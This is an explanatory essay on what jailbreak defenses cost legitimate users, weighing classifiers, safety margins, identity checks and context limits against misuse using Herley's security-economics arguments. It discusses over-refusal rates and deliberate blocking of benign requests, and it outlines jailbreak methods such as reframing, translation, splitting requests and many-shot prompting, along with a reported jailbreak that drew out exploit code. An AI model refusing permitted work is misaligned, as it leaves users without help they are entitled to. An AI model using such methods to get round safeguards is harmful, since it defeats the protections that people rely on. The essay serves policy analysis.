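# What jailbreak defenses cost legitimate users, and how to weigh that against the misuse they prevent

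## Jailbreaks, safeguards and false positives

A jailbreak is a way of prompting an AI model that gets past its safeguards, the measures a company takes to stop people from misusing the model. A chatbot will normally refuse an outright request for working malware, but a jailbreak puts the same request in a form that the safeguards miss. The user might present it as a programming exercise, translate it into a language that safety training covered poorly, break it into innocent-looking pieces, or build up to it gradually over a long conversation. In *SoK*, a survey of such attacks and the defenses against them, Wang, Ji and colleagues (2025) count a jailbreak as successful only if the model's answer is useful for the harmful goal.

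The basic defense is refusal training, in which the company teaches the model to turn down harmful requests. This works most of the time, but an attacker only needs it to fail once. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety report on a model released that September, includes results for jailbreak prompts written to defeat the company's earlier models. With the other safeguards switched off, Astra refused 91.5% of the cybersecurity prompts, compared with 59% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. The other 8.5% still got through. If every new attempt had an independent 8.5% chance of working, an attacker would have slightly better than even odds of succeeding at least once in eight attempts.

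Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) concedes that it is "probably impossible to make any AI model fully robust" to jailbreaks. Labs therefore stack several imperfect defenses, known as defense in depth, and hope that one will catch what another misses. *Jailbreaking Attacks vs. Content Safety Filters* (Xin, Chen and colleagues, 2025) offers some evidence for this approach. It tested well-known jailbreaks against separate filters placed before and after the model, and found that nearly every technique could be detected by at least one filter. But a lab that ran all of those filters at once would also accumulate their false positives, and the same study found that the balance between catching attacks and sparing ordinary users could be improved.

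An episode from June 2026 shows how jailbreak defenses can burden legitimate users. Three days after Anthropic released its Claude Fable 5 model, the US government put export controls on it after learning that Amazon researchers had prompted the model into identifying software vulnerabilities and, in one case, writing code that demonstrated an exploit. Anthropic could not check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended the model for everyone for nearly three weeks. Anthropic said the jailbreak had exposed only routine defensive work, and its own tests showed that several weaker models could do the same things. It still trained a new filter, which blocks the technique more than 99% of the time but also flags more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging.

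### One request, layer by layer

A systems administrator who wants help checking whether a known flaw affects the company's servers is a benign user, because the request serves no harmful purpose, whatever its topic. Labs arrange their safeguards differently and not every request goes through all of them, but the rough order is as follows.

Account checks come before the administrator types anything. According to Anthropic's *Identity verification on Claude*, some users must show a physical government ID and may have to take a live selfie, which an outside firm collects and holds. A blurry photo or an expired passport is enough to fail. OpenAI's *Why am I being asked to verify my identity?* says the company makes no exceptions to its own ID requests. For accounts it rates as higher risk, OpenAI also makes Astra refuse most dual-use requests (those useful for both legitimate and harmful ends)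 that the model would normally answer, so two colleagues could type the same question and get different results. Trusted access programs instead give vetted people or organizations a model with fewer restrictions.

The next safeguard is the input classifier. A classifier is a separate, usually smaller AI system that judges whether to block a request or an answer. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5* explains that classifiers run on every request and cover everything the model reads, including files and web results. A server log full of attack code could therefore trigger a block even if the administrator typed nothing suspicious. Anthropic also deliberately blocks some requests it considers probably benign so that fewer harmful ones get through. It calls these requests the safety margin, and made the margin much wider for Fable 5 than for any earlier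 model.

The administrator usually sees a notice, and a less capable model answers instead. The conversation stays on the weaker model until the user switches back, but switching back can trigger the same block again because the original message is still there. If the user has turned off automatic switching, the conversation pauses instead. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5* lists attempts to extract the model's internal reasoning among the requests that Anthropic blocks outright, with no fallback. For certain topics, including biology, Anthropic bills for requests it blocks before any answer appears, to discourage coordinated attacks on the safeguards.

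A delay is more typical at OpenAI. OpenAI's *Additional safety checks for biological and cybersecurity requests* says that an answer may take longer while a check runs, and that the answer then either continues or does not appear. In mid-2026, OpenAI told users that with GPT-5.6, a run of flagged requests could lead to extra checks on every message from an account, whatever the topic.

If the request gets this far, the model itself may refuse it. Over-refusal is the usual term for a model refusing a benign request, as distinct from a classifier blocking it. The administrator may get a plain refusal, or a polite answer with little content, which is harder to recognize as a refusal. Training a model to handle dangerous requests more safely can also make it refuse more benign ones. On OpenAI's biology tests, the share of safe responses to the most severe prompts rose from 94.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol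 to 99.8% for Astra, while over-refusal of benign prompts doubled from 1.1% to 2.2%.

An output classifier then checks the answer as it forms. In higher-risk uses of Astra, classifiers monitor the model's internal activations, the numbers it computes while producing text. If these resemble the patterns that precede harmful content, the text pauses while a second system checks it, then either resumes or ends. OpenAI's *Cybersecurity checks* warns developers whose software calls the model directly that an error can arrive in the middle of an answer. Interruptions are more annoying when the model is working as an agent, carrying out a long task with little supervision. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) tells users that safety checks can "slow, pause, or stop legitimate work", including long-running tasks and work with no obvious link to security.

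The last layer operates after the conversation. Accounts with enough flags get a deeper automated review and sometimes a human one. The administrator may hear nothing, or may get a warning, tighter restrictions, a suggestion to apply for trusted access, or a ban. A mistake can also affect other people. If a company's software does not give each of its users a separate identifier, OpenAI may suspend the whole organization over suspicious activity in its traffic. Identifiers limit the effect to one person, but according to an OpenAI developer guide, the company cannot currently unblock an identifier once it has fully blocked it. OpenAI calls account-level enforcement "a coarse tool" in a dual-use field.

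A safeguard can also act without the user noticing. Anthropic at first made some of Fable 5's safeguards invisible, then apologized and made them visible. In a statement quoted in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (Zvi Mowshowitz, 2026), the company explained that visible safeguards are easier to work around, so keeping them robust would mean more false positives for a while.

### Counting the errors

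A safeguard can fail by blocking a benign request (a false positive) or by letting a harmful one through. How many of each error a lab should expect depends on three quantities. The figures in this table are invented.

| Measure | Definition | Invented figure | In one million requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base rate | Share of all requests that are in fact harmful | 0.001% | 10 harmful, 999,990 benign |
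| Recall | Share of harmful requests that the safeguard catches | 95% | 9 or 10 harmful requests caught |
| False positive rate | Share of benign requests that the safeguard blocks or diverts | 0.5% | About 5,000 benign requests blocked |

This safeguard correctly classifies 99.5% of benign requests and 95% of harmful ones. But it blocks about 5,000 benign requests for every 9 or 10 harmful ones, so only about one blocked request in 530 is harmful. The base rate of harmful requests in the example is so low that even a small error rate on benign requests produces far more false positives than correct blocks. Improving recall to 100% would catch, on average, half a request more. If 1,000 of the million requests were harmful, the same safeguard would stop 950 of them and still block about 5,000 benign ones, or roughly five for each harmful one.

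Judging a safeguard that wrongly blocks 5,000 users and stops 10 harmful requests requires comparing the harm from each wrongful block with the harm each stopped request would have done, as well as counting them. Suppose that each wrongly blocked user loses two minutes rewording the question, which comes to about 170 hours in total. That loss is well worth accepting if one of the harmful requests would have ended with ransomware on a hospital network. If all ten came from people who could have found the same material with a search engine, the 170 hours were lost for no benefit.

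SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies catastrophic biological risks, tested Astra with its safeguards on. OpenAI reports that the system refused 82.9% of the requests SecureBio had marked for refusal and allowed 95.3% of the benign ones. In the table's terms, that is a recall of 82.9% and a false positive rate of 4.7%. GPT-5.6 Sol had a recall of 66.2% and a false positive rate of 1%, so the newer system caught more of the requests marked for refusal but also blocked nearly five times as many benign ones. These rates come from a biology test and don't measure the share of all ChatGPT messages that get blocked.

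A per-request rate can also mislead about how often individual users are wrongly blocked. At 0.5% per request, someone who sends 200 requests would have a 63% chance of at least one wrongful block if blocks were random. But the classifiers look for particular subjects, so a virologist may be wrongly blocked every day and a novelist never.

A classifier's false positive rate depends on which users the lab counts as benign. Anthropic sorts cybersecurity requests into four categories, from prohibited uses such as ransomware to benign ones such as debugging. One of the middle categories, "high-risk dual use", includes penetration testing, the authorized hacking of a client's systems to find weaknesses. Fable 5's classifiers are meant to block that category, even though it is part of the daily work of security professionals. A tester with a signed contract would call the block a false positive,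 but a lab that checks only whether the classifier did what its designers intended would count it as a success. A reported false positive rate can therefore look low because the lab left such people out of it.

### Who pays

A false positive rate covers only the burdens on people who are blocked, who may lose an answer, have to reword a request, get a weaker model or restart an agent task. Safeguards also burden everyone else, and would do so even if a classifier never made a mistake. Wang and colleagues measure two of these wider burdens: the delay a filter adds to each response and the memory it takes up on the chips that run the model. Searching for jailbreaks also uses computing power. One measured part of OpenAI's automated testing of Astra took an estimated 200,000 GPU-hours, excluding the models doing the attacking. A related system, which watches for unauthorized actions by the model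 itself, runs whenever Astra uses tools, at what OpenAI calls "significant compute cost". Some of this burden presumably reaches customers through prices or usage limits.

Safeguards also burden all users in ways that are harder to put in dollars. Mowshowitz notes that Fable 5 came with a requirement that Anthropic keep users' data for 30 days. OpenAI delayed parts of Astra's development and release for several weeks while it strengthened its protections, so even people who would never have triggered a classifier had to wait.

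People disagree about how much of this burden on users is justified. Researchers in usable security, who study how protective measures affect users, have found that the burden of such measures can outweigh the harm they prevent. Others hold that when misuse could be catastrophic, broad blocking is justified even if it frustrates a great many users. A more technical camp expects better classifiers to remove most of the burden, and can point to Anthropic's revised biology classifier, which triggers on far fewer benign requests than the version Fable 5 launched with. Supporters of trusted access prefer to keep strict limits for unverified users and relax them for verified ones. OpenAI has taken this approach in cybersecurity, where it acknowledges that its safeguards may affect developers and security professionals.

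These views overlap, and a lab could act on several of them at once. Where they conflict, the disagreement is largely about three factual questions: how often safeguards interfere with benign users, how much each instance harms those users, and how much misuse the safeguards prevent.

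## The view that security measures often cost users more than they save

Security specialists have long told people to choose strong passwords, check web addresses and heed browser warnings, and people have mostly ignored them. Cormac Herley, a researcher at Microsoft, argued in *So Long, And No Thanks for the Externalities* (2009) that users who reject this advice are making a rational economic choice, because following it would cost them more than the attacks do. Other common explanations were that users are lazy or that the tools are too hard to use.

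An attack causes direct losses, such as money stolen from a bank account. It also causes indirect losses, which Herley calls externalities because the criminal does not bear them. Victims spend hours sorting things out with the bank, the bank handles more support calls, and everyone else puts effort into avoiding similar attacks. Herley gives the example of a spam campaign that sent 350 million messages and brought in $2,731 of sales. If 1% of the messages reached an inbox and each took up two seconds of someone's time, the recipients lost 1,944 hours. At twice the US minimum wage, that time is worth about $28,000, ten times what the spammer made.

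Security advice reduces direct losses from attacks, but the effort of following it is an indirect loss. Herley thinks this is usually a bad trade because the advice applies to everyone every day, while only a few people fall victim to a given attack in any year.

### Seconds a day

Suppose an attack catches 1% of users each year, and each victim spends 10 hours recovering. Averaged over all users, that is six minutes a year, or just under one second a day. If following a piece of security advice takes longer than that each day, users as a group lose more time to the advice than to the attack, even if the advice prevents every attack.

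Let p be the share of users who fall victim each year and H the harm to each victim. The attack then costs the average user p × H a year. Advice that lowers p by Δp saves the average user Δp × H, and it is worth following only if it costs less than that. Advice that costs more than p × H does more harm than the attack. Herley complains that security experts asked only whether advice reduced the risk at all, a test that almost any precaution passes.

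The easy test assigns no value to users' time. Herley values an hour from each of the 180 million American adults then online at $2.6 billion, using twice the minimum wage. At that rate, a minute a day from each comes to $15.9 billion a year.

Experts also tended to justify precautions by the worst that could happen without them. But the average user's loss is only the victim's loss multiplied by the chance of becoming a victim. Phishing, in which a fake website or message tricks people into giving away their passwords, caught about 0.37% of users a year according to the estimates Herley used, so describing what happens to a victim overstates the average user's loss about 270 times. Herley summarized the argument as "a pound of prevention is not better than an ounce of cure" in Gantenbein's 2011 profile of him, *A fresh perspective on internet security*.

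### Passwords, phishing and certificate warnings

Herley lists seven common password rules. Users should make passwords long, mix in special characters, avoid dictionary words, never write them down, never share them, change them often and never reuse them. The first five do nothing against phishing or keyloggers (programs that record what someone types), because a thief who captures a password gets a strong one as easily as a weak one. Strength does help against guessing, but a six-digit PIN is enough on a website that locks an account after several wrong attempts. The average user had 6.5 passwords for 25 accounts, so giving every account its own password would have nearly quadrupled the number to remember, and it would have protected users only in a fairly narrow set of cases. Nobody had good data on how many break-ins the rules prevented, so Herley could show that they burdened users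 but could not quantify the benefit.

Phishing is the example with the best numbers. Herley and a colleague had estimated American phishing losses at $60 million a year, or 33 cents for each adult online, which is about 2.6 minutes of work at the minimum wage. Victims also lose time. If 0.37% of users each spend 10 hours clearing up, the average across all users is 2.2 minutes a year, or 0.36 seconds a day. The standard advice was to check web addresses for fakes, which requires knowing, for instance, that a criminal's web address can contain a bank's name. Herley assumes that this checking takes a minute a day, and calculates that it would waste 164 times as much of users' time as phishing does.

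The minute a day is a guess, and it may be too high, since a sensible person might check only the few links that look odd. But a minute a day adds up to six hours a year, while stolen money and cleanup time together are equivalent to less than five minutes a year for the average user.

Users had even less to gain than these averages suggest, because banks covered most of the stolen money. US rules limited a customer's liability to $50 if the customer reported the theft promptly, and several large banks promised to refund everything. The banks also had indirect costs. If one in ten of Wells Fargo's 48 million customers had needed help resetting a password, at an estimated $10 each, the bank would have spent $48 million, almost as much as the whole country lost to phishing.

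Certificate warnings are Herley's most extreme case. A browser shows one when it cannot confirm a website's identity, and Firefox users at the time had to click through several increasingly alarming screens to get past it. Almost all of these warnings came from legitimate sites whose certificates had expired or did not match the site's name. Phishing sites rarely used certificates, so they usually set off no warning. Herley could find no evidence that a certificate warning had ever saved a user from harm, and concluded that approximately 100% of the warnings were false positives. Certificates themselves were still worth having because they protect traffic from interception.

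These figures describe the web of 2009, and some of the advice is now out of date. Herley wrote that much of the advice was beneficial but took users too much effort to follow. He wanted security experts to find out how often people actually fall victim, aim education at those most at risk, retire old advice and rank the rest. *Costs and benefits of authentication advice* (2020) extended his approach into a formal method for listing the costs and benefits of any kind of security advice.

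### Effort as a budget

Herley mostly examines one piece of advice at a time, but people at work have to deal with many rules at once. For *The Compliance Budget* (2008), Beautement, Sasse and Wonham interviewed 17 employees of two large companies about why they did or did not follow security policies. The employees weighed the drawbacks and benefits of compliance for themselves, and those they thought it had for the company. Beautement and colleagues concluded that people comply up to a certain point and then stop. A company should therefore treat its employees' willingness to comply as a limited budget and use it where it matters most. On this view, a trivial rule has a hidden drawback, because it uses up patience that employees may need for a more important rule.

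Seventeen interviews are not enough to establish the size of the budget, but a larger study found much the same behavior. Kirlappos, Parkin and Sasse (2014), in *Learning from "Shadow Security"*, analyzed interviews with 118 employees of a multinational company. All of them understood that the information they handled was important, and 108 said they took active steps to protect it. When the official rules got in the way of their work, some devised substitutes that might be less secure in theory but let them do their jobs. Kirlappos and colleagues call this shadow security, because the company's security staff usually could not see it. The employees had volunteered in response to a company newsletter, so they were probably more conscientious than average, and carelessness alone probably doesn't explain why some worked around the rules.

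A burdensome rule can therefore take time from the employees who obey it and lead others to replace it with something the company hasn't checked.

### Claims that nobody can disprove

Herley (2016), in *Unfalsifiability of security claims*, gave a logical reason why organizations rarely drop precautions, even those that may burden users more than they protect them. Suppose an expert says that a password must have at least eight characters to be secure. Disproving this would require a shorter password that is secure, but nobody can observe that a password is secure, only that no one has broken it so far. Herley reports using a six-letter lowercase password at a major online retailer for fifteen years without incident, but this doesn't disprove the expert's claim, because someone could still break the password later.

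One successful attack can refute the claim that a security measure is sufficient, but no observation can refute the claim that it is necessary. So a newly discovered attack can justify adding a measure, while no observation can justify removing one. "The stuff has been accreting for 40 years," Herley told Gantenbein.

The claim that a measure merely improves security has the same problem. If a study finds no difference between people who use the measure and people who don't, its defenders have three good replies. A backup measure may show no effect for years, just as lifeboats make no difference to a voyage unless the ship sinks. Attackers may be using an easier route for now. And if an attack hits one user in a million each year, researchers would have to follow millions of people for several years to detect any effect. An AI lab could give all three replies, and the first suits defense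 in depth especially well.

If every such claim is accepted, the demands on users add up. Herley cites a calculation that remembering a separate random password for each of 100 accounts is equivalent to memorizing the first 1,362 places of pi. Waste also matters more when it recurs. An unnecessary demand on users takes effort every day, whereas a company that runs an unnecessary mathematical check on a piece of software wastes that effort only once.

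Herley proposes stating in advance when a security measure should make a visible difference, so that finding no difference would count against it. No result could disprove the claim "This filter makes the model safer," but a test could disprove the claim that skilled testers given 100 hours will extract fewer dangerous answers with the filter on than with it off. Passing such a test would still show only that the filter works against the testers, not whether real attackers would have tried the same thing or what harm they would have done.

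### Whether people choose as well as Herley assumes

Herley treats users' behavior as evidence in itself: they have turned the advice down, so it must cost too much. Redmiles, Mazurek and Dickerson (2018), in *Dancing Pigs or Externalities?*, tested whether people really weigh security decisions that well. (The title refers to a saying among security experts that users who have to choose between security and dancing pigs will pick the pigs every time.)

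Researchers recruited 150 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs, and gave each an account at a make-believe bank. Participants could keep or earn up to $5 of real money by logging in once a day for five days. A program "hacked" accounts at random and emptied them. Participants knew the risk, which was 1%, 20% or 50% depending on their group. They could add two-factor authentication, which meant typing a code from a text message at every login, and they knew whether it would stop 50% or 90% of hacks.

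This let the researchers work out which choice was better for each person. By their formula, halving a 1% risk of losing $5 is worth 2.5 cents, less than the value of the participants' time. Removing 90% of a 50% risk of the same loss is worth $2.25, far more than the value of their time.

In the first round, 48% of participants made the better choice, about the same as chance, and in the second, 58% did. People chose better when the risk was high. At the highest level, 63% chose correctly in the first round and 75% in the second, compared with 33% and 46% at the lowest. The extra step was never worth taking at the lowest risk, so most people in that group seem to have accepted protection that cost more than it saved, the opposite of what experts complain about. That result deserves some caution because it is hard to reconcile with another finding in the same paper, that people turned on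 two-factor authentication more often as the risk rose. Habit mattered more than the odds did, with first-round choices explaining about 35% of the variation in second-round choices.

The experiment weakens one part of Herley's argument. If people choose this unreliably even when they know the exact odds, their rejection of a piece of advice is poor evidence that it isn't worth following. People may think harder about their own savings than about the few dollars at stake in the experiment, but outside an experiment nobody tells them the odds.

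Herley's cost-benefit rule doesn't depend on how well people choose, and here the study supports him. Redmiles and colleagues used their measured costs to estimate the effect of Mechanical Turk offering its workers two-factor authentication. They assumed that a quarter of the workers faced a 20% chance of a hack each year and the rest a 1% chance. If everyone used it, every 1,000 workers would spend $275 worth of time a week to save $148. If only those who stood to gain used it, the totals would be $32 spent and $128 saved. Targeting the measure would therefore keep most of the benefit for less than an eighth of the cost. The researchers chose the risk levels arbitrarily, and they left out the time and distress of recovering from a hack. Counting those losses would make the protection worthwhile for more people.

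### Limits on context and conversation length

Among AI safeguards, Herley's argument applies most directly to limits on how much text a model accepts. These limits apply to everyone, whereas a classifier mainly burdens the people whose requests it flags.

Anthropic's *Many-shot jailbreaking* (2024) reported that very long inputs could weaken a model's refusals. The simplest way to prevent this entirely was to shorten the context window, the amount of text a model can take in at once, but Anthropic wanted users to keep the benefits of longer inputs. Training the model to refuse such inputs only delayed the failure, since a still longer input got through. Classifying and modifying the input before it reached the model worked better, in one case cutting the attack's success rate from 61% to 2%.

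Once the cheaper defense is in place, the only additional attacks a shorter window stops are those that defense misses, but it takes up just as much of users' time. Suppose, with invented figures, that 100 million people use a chatbot, and that a short window takes each of them an average of five extra seconds a day to split up documents and repeat things the model has lost. That is about 139,000 hours a day, or roughly $735 million a year at Herley's rate of $14.50 an hour. To be worthwhile, the shorter window would have to prevent more than $735 million of harm a year that the other safeguards would have let through. It would do nothing about jailbreaks that fit into a short message, so some attackers would switch to those.

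AI developers instead made context windows longer. At the start of 2023, a typical window held about 4,000 tokens (the fragments of words that models process), roughly the length of a long essay. By April 2024, some models accepted a million tokens or more, the length of several long novels. Windows of that size have since become common among leading models.

In February 2023, soon after adding a chatbot to its Bing search engine, Microsoft capped conversations at 5 turns and each user at 50 turns a day, a turn being one question and one reply. Microsoft's *The new Bing & Edge – Updates to Chat* reported that the vast majority of users found their answers within 5 turns, and that only about 1% of conversations had 50 or more messages. The 1% figure is a poor guide to how many people would reach the limit, because a conversation of 50 messages is far longer than 5 turns. It also doesn't measure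 how much people valued their longer chats, so the cap may have affected users more than these figures suggest.

Many users wanted the longer chats back. Within a week, Microsoft's *The new Bing and Edge – Increasing Limits on Chat Sessions* announced an increase to six turns per conversation and a counter to show users when they were about to run out. By June, according to Search Engine Land's *Bing Chat increases chat turns, adds visuals to travel queries*, users could have 30 turns in a conversation and 300 in a day.

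The cap was only partly a safeguard against misuse. Microsoft's *The new Bing & Edge – Learning from our first week* explained that in sessions of 15 or more questions, the chatbot could become repetitive or users could provoke it into answers that were unhelpful or in the wrong tone. That may be why the cap was easy to loosen, since Microsoft could watch how the chatbot behaved in longer conversations and raise the limit gradually. If the company had said the cap was needed to stop undiscovered jailbreaks, no observation could have shown that six turns were safe, let alone 30.

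### How AI safeguards differ from security advice

Someone who ignores advice about phishing bears the risk personally, even if the bank refunds the money, whereas AI safeguards mostly protect other people. When a classifier blocks an answer to a chemistry student's question, the student gets almost nothing in return, because they were unlikely to be a victim of the misuse it is meant to prevent. The student has good reason to resent the block even if it is well worth having. Users' complaints are therefore good evidence of how much a safeguard burdens them, but almost no evidence of how much harm it prevents.

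Herley's own examples partly share this problem. When Shostack + Friends' *Rational Ignorance*, a blog post, welcomed the 2009 paper, a reader named Patrick Sweeney objected that attackers collect hijacked computers and use them against other systems. A careless user's mistake can therefore harm strangers, and counting only what users and their banks lose misses that harm. The post proposed insurance as an alternative to more precautions. If phishing losses are rare and modest, people could pay about a dollar a year into a pool that compensates the victims. Herley replied that pooling was promising. It suits stolen money, which an insurer can replace, but a payout could not undo an engineered epidemic.

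The second difference makes AI safeguards look worse. Herley remarks that bad security advice fails to do its full damage only because users ignore it, so the $15.9 billion a year was never actually lost. Users can't ignore a classifier, so a badly designed one harms them from the day the lab switches it on.

Users can evade the safeguard or switch to another product, much as the employees in the shadow security study found their own substitutes for official rules. Neither is good for the lab. A benign user who keeps rewording a blocked request can look much like an attacker probing for a weakness, and OpenAI has added extra checks to accounts after a run of flagged requests. A user who leaves disappears from the lab's statistics, so a drop in wrongful blocks might mean that the classifier has improved or that the people it used to block have left. Malicious users can leave too, so the benefit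 of a safeguard depends partly on what competing products allow.

The compliance budget also applies to measures that need users' cooperation. Identity checks and applications for trusted access, for example, help only the legitimate users who are willing to complete them. A security researcher who has already put up with a month of wrongful blocks may not bother to apply.

The estimate of harm is the hardest part of Herley's method to apply to jailbreak defenses. Phishing is common enough that researchers could roughly estimate the number of victims and their losses. A lab might be able to do the same for everyday misuse such as fraud, but it has no past catastrophes to count. Suppose the invented length limit that cost users $735 million a year was meant to prevent a disaster that would do $1 trillion of damage. It would pay for itself if it lowered the chance of the disaster by about 0.07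 percentage points a year, but nobody can measure such a small change in the probability of something that has never happened. The arithmetic of Herley's rule still holds, but the answer depends almost entirely on a guess, and people who fear a catastrophe will guess high.

The lack of data doesn't favor the safeguards either. When a lab says a measure is necessary to prevent a catastrophe, it makes the kind of claim that Herley showed no observation could refute. If the catastrophe doesn't happen, the measure may have prevented it or may have wasted everyone's time.

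A defender of Herley's view can also reply that a total for society includes everyone, so an hour that a safeguard takes from a nurse or a programmer counts the same whether the benefit goes to them or to a stranger. Herley compared the whole population's effort with its losses, and never required that the people who made the effort be the ones who gained. Fewer users will willingly accept a safeguard that benefits third parties, but that doesn't affect whether the gains exceed the losses. Uncertainty about the harm also doesn't justify counting users' time as zero, which was the mistake Herley accused security experts of making.

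Labs do have more reason than those experts to care about users' time, because frustrated customers can cancel. But users' losses affect a lab only to the extent that they reduce its business, and harm to third parties affects it only through lawsuits, regulation or bad publicity. A lab that considered only its own interests could therefore block too much or too little.

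## The view that broad blocking is justified when misuse could be catastrophic

Herley's method suits common, individually modest harms such as stolen passwords, but labs that block broadly are worried about rare and enormous ones. In 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI each released a model and warned users that they expected its safeguards to interrupt a good deal of harmless work. They reasoned that a wrongly blocked user loses a little, while one successful misuse of a very capable model could be catastrophic.

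Let p be the chance that a request is harmful, H the harm it would do if the model answered, and C the loss to a benign user whose request the lab blocks. Blocking does less damage on average than answering when p × H is greater than (1 − p) × C, which is the same as p being greater than C / (C + H).

Suppose, to use invented figures, that a wrongful block wastes $1 worth of a user's time. If a harmful answer would lead to a $1,000 fraud, the lab should block any request with more than about a 1 in 1,000 chance of being harmful. If one harmful answer in a million would lead to a $1 trillion disaster, the expected harm from each is $1 million, and the lab should block any request with more than a 1 in a million chance of being harmful. When 1 request in 100,000 is harmful, as in the first section's example, a request could seem several times less likely than average to be harmful and still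 be worth blocking.

No classifier can measure chances that small, so a lab can't use the rule to decide exactly which requests to block. The rule still explains why a lab might deliberately block requests it believes are harmless.

### How the safety margin works

Anthropic's safety margin is the clearest example. Anthropic places cybersecurity requests on a spectrum from benign to harmful, with ambiguous ones in between. A request to find vulnerabilities is ambiguous because it could come from a defender or an attacker, while a request to build a chain of exploits is clearly harmful. Anthropic starts blocking within the benign region, before requests become ambiguous, so a request has to look very clearly safe to get through.

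Suppose the classifier scores each request from 0 (plainly harmless) to 100 (plainly harmful). Without any disguise, ambiguous requests score at least 50 and harmful ones at least 80. A jailbreak disguises a request so that it scores lower. If the lab blocks every request that scores 50 or more, an attacker has to lower a harmful request's score by more than 30 points to get an answer. Blocking from 30 up raises that to more than 50 points.

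A weaker disguise that lowers a request's score by only 20 points would still get some requests past the stricter classifier, but only those with a true score below 50, all of which are benign. The attacker would technically have jailbroken the model but gained nothing dangerous. In exchange for this protection, the lab blocks every undisguised benign request that scores between 30 and 50.

Anthropic calls this a minor jailbreak, a category that also includes some jailbreaks that get the model to answer ambiguous requests. A narrow harmful jailbreak gets one specific dangerous behavior out of the model, and a universal jailbreak unlocks a whole class of them. At the end of June, Anthropic said that all the reported jailbreaks of Fable 5 were minor, including the Amazon technique that led to the model's suspension. The margin helps less when an attacker disguises a request very well, because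 a request whose meaning is completely hidden from the classifier will get through wherever the lab draws the line.

Anthropic gives no formula for how wide the margin should be. The stakes clearly matter, and a classifier that often misclassifies requests needs a wider margin. Visible blocks also require a wider margin. Partly for this reason, Anthropic initially hid its limits on AI development work, before the backlash that Fortune (2026) reported.

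A safety margin can also grow because the lab starts defending the margin itself. Anthropic's new filter against the Amazon technique, for example, added false positives to block what the company considered routine defensive work. Anthropic was under heavy government pressure, so this may have been unavoidable. But a lab that treats every breach of its safety margin as dangerous will soon need a second margin to protect the first. Precautions would then accumulate as Herley described for passwords.

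### The launch of Claude Fable 5

In April 2026, Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview, the first of a new class of more powerful models, to a limited group of security teams and companies that maintain critical software. On June 9 it released the successor in two versions. Mythos 5 went to vetted partners, and Fable 5, the same underlying model with more safeguards, went to everyone.

According to Anthropic, Fable 5's new classifiers covered cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and distillation (using one model's answers to train another). Flagged requests went to Claude Opus 4.8, the company's next most capable model. This happened in fewer than 5% of sessions. Anthropic described the safeguards as "stricter than would be ideal" and said it had wanted to release the model soon, even if that meant blocking too much.

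Fallback is important to Anthropic's case because it makes each false positive less harmful. App users whose requests were blocked still got an answer from the model that had been Anthropic's best widely available one until that day. But developers whose software called the model directly got an error unless they had set up a fallback.

Fable 5's restrictions were strictest in biology. Anthropic's earlier classifiers had blocked a narrow set of questions about biological weapons, but the company was no longer sure this was enough. It worried that well-resourced groups would seek the model's help, and that the model had become much better at real scientific work. Anthropic later confirmed that it had intentionally blocked almost all biology queries at launch because misuse "could potentially be catastrophic", even though it knew this would frustrate legitimate users.

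The company also argued that a narrower block would be easy to evade, since dangerous biology often looks like medicine. Making a live vaccine requires growing the pathogen it protects against. Scientists developed captopril, a blood pressure drug, by isolating components of snake venom that make blood pressure crash. A competent attacker could present a weapons project as this kind of research, and the classifier can use only the conversation to detect it.

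Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) gives the evidence behind these fears. Six biologists with PhDs, each paired with an expert in using language models, used Mythos 5 to work on a beneficial plant pathology problem. Teams with generalist biologists did better overall than teams with plant pathologists, which suggests that the model could make up for missing specialist knowledge. Graders estimated that the teams' two days of work would normally have taken 40 to 95 working days. Six teams is a small sample, and the time saved is an estimate, but a similar speedup for someone designing a pathogen would be alarming.

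Mythos 5 nevertheless fell short of Anthropic's threshold for novel biological and chemical weapons, the company concluded. To cross it, a model would have to replace the world-leading specialists that such a project needs. Mythos 5 rarely came up with original approaches and sometimes carried out plans despite noticing flaws in them, and Anthropic could not test experimentally whether its biological designs would work. Anthropic judged the catastrophic risk from novel weapons to be low, but higher than for any previous model and highly uncertain.

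Blocking requests also doesn't prevent theft. Anthropic cites state weapons programs as one reason for caution. But it says a sophisticated, determined state could have a significant chance of getting the model's biological capabilities without the safeguards, for example by stealing its weights (the numbers that make up the trained model). The classifiers therefore matter most against groups skilled enough to use the model's help but not skilled enough to steal the model.

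Anthropic's own assessment seems to weaken the case for broad blocking in cybersecurity. It put Mythos 5 in the lower of its two tiers of cyber risk, where models can help with attacks that use known techniques but still need people to carry out large operations. Anthropic blocked a wide range of offensive and dual-use work anyway because the model had performed strongly in its tests.

### OpenAI's warning about Astra

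GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released on September 3, 2026, was the first model the company had rated Critical for cybersecurity. OpenAI gives this rating to a model that can find unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems and write working exploits for them without human help, or that can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets when given only a general goal.

Astra received the rating partly because it broke into a well-protected browser. When the browser opened a file Astra had prepared, the attack escaped the browser's sandbox and ran commands on the computer. In a separate test built from 20 recently disclosed flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine, Astra found and used two more that were previously unknown.

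OpenAI told users to expect more friction at launch than it planned to keep, even in work unrelated to security. If a monitor paused a task in ChatGPT or Codex, the company's coding tool, the user might have to review an action before continuing. A task running through a developer's own software would stop instead.

Some of this friction came from monitors that check for unauthorized actions by Astra itself. These monitors can pause a task even when nobody doubts the user's intentions, so trusted access to advanced cybersecurity features wouldn't necessarily prevent the pauses.

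OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that, on difficult requests from real use and adversarial testing, Astra handled unsafe requests better than GPT-5.6 Sol and refused fewer harmless ones. The improvement didn't extend to biology, where over-refusal doubled on OpenAI's tests. But much of the friction OpenAI expected presumably came from the checks around the model, since the model had evidently not become more cautious in general.

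Android Central's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra with hacking risks in check* reports that people could use Astra at launch for defensive tasks such as secure code review, but not for creating exploits. OpenAI gave the advanced security features to a small group of testers first and planned to expand access later.

### The alternative of waiting

Anthropic defends Fable 5's wide biology block by comparing it with delaying the release. It estimates that waiting until the safeguards were much better would have kept the model from users for weeks or months. The writer Zvi Mowshowitz makes the same comparison more forcefully in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*. Mowshowitz argues that users who complained about getting Opus for 5% of their requests were comparing Fable with an unrestricted model that Anthropic was never going to offer, when the practical alternative was getting Opus for all of their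 requests.

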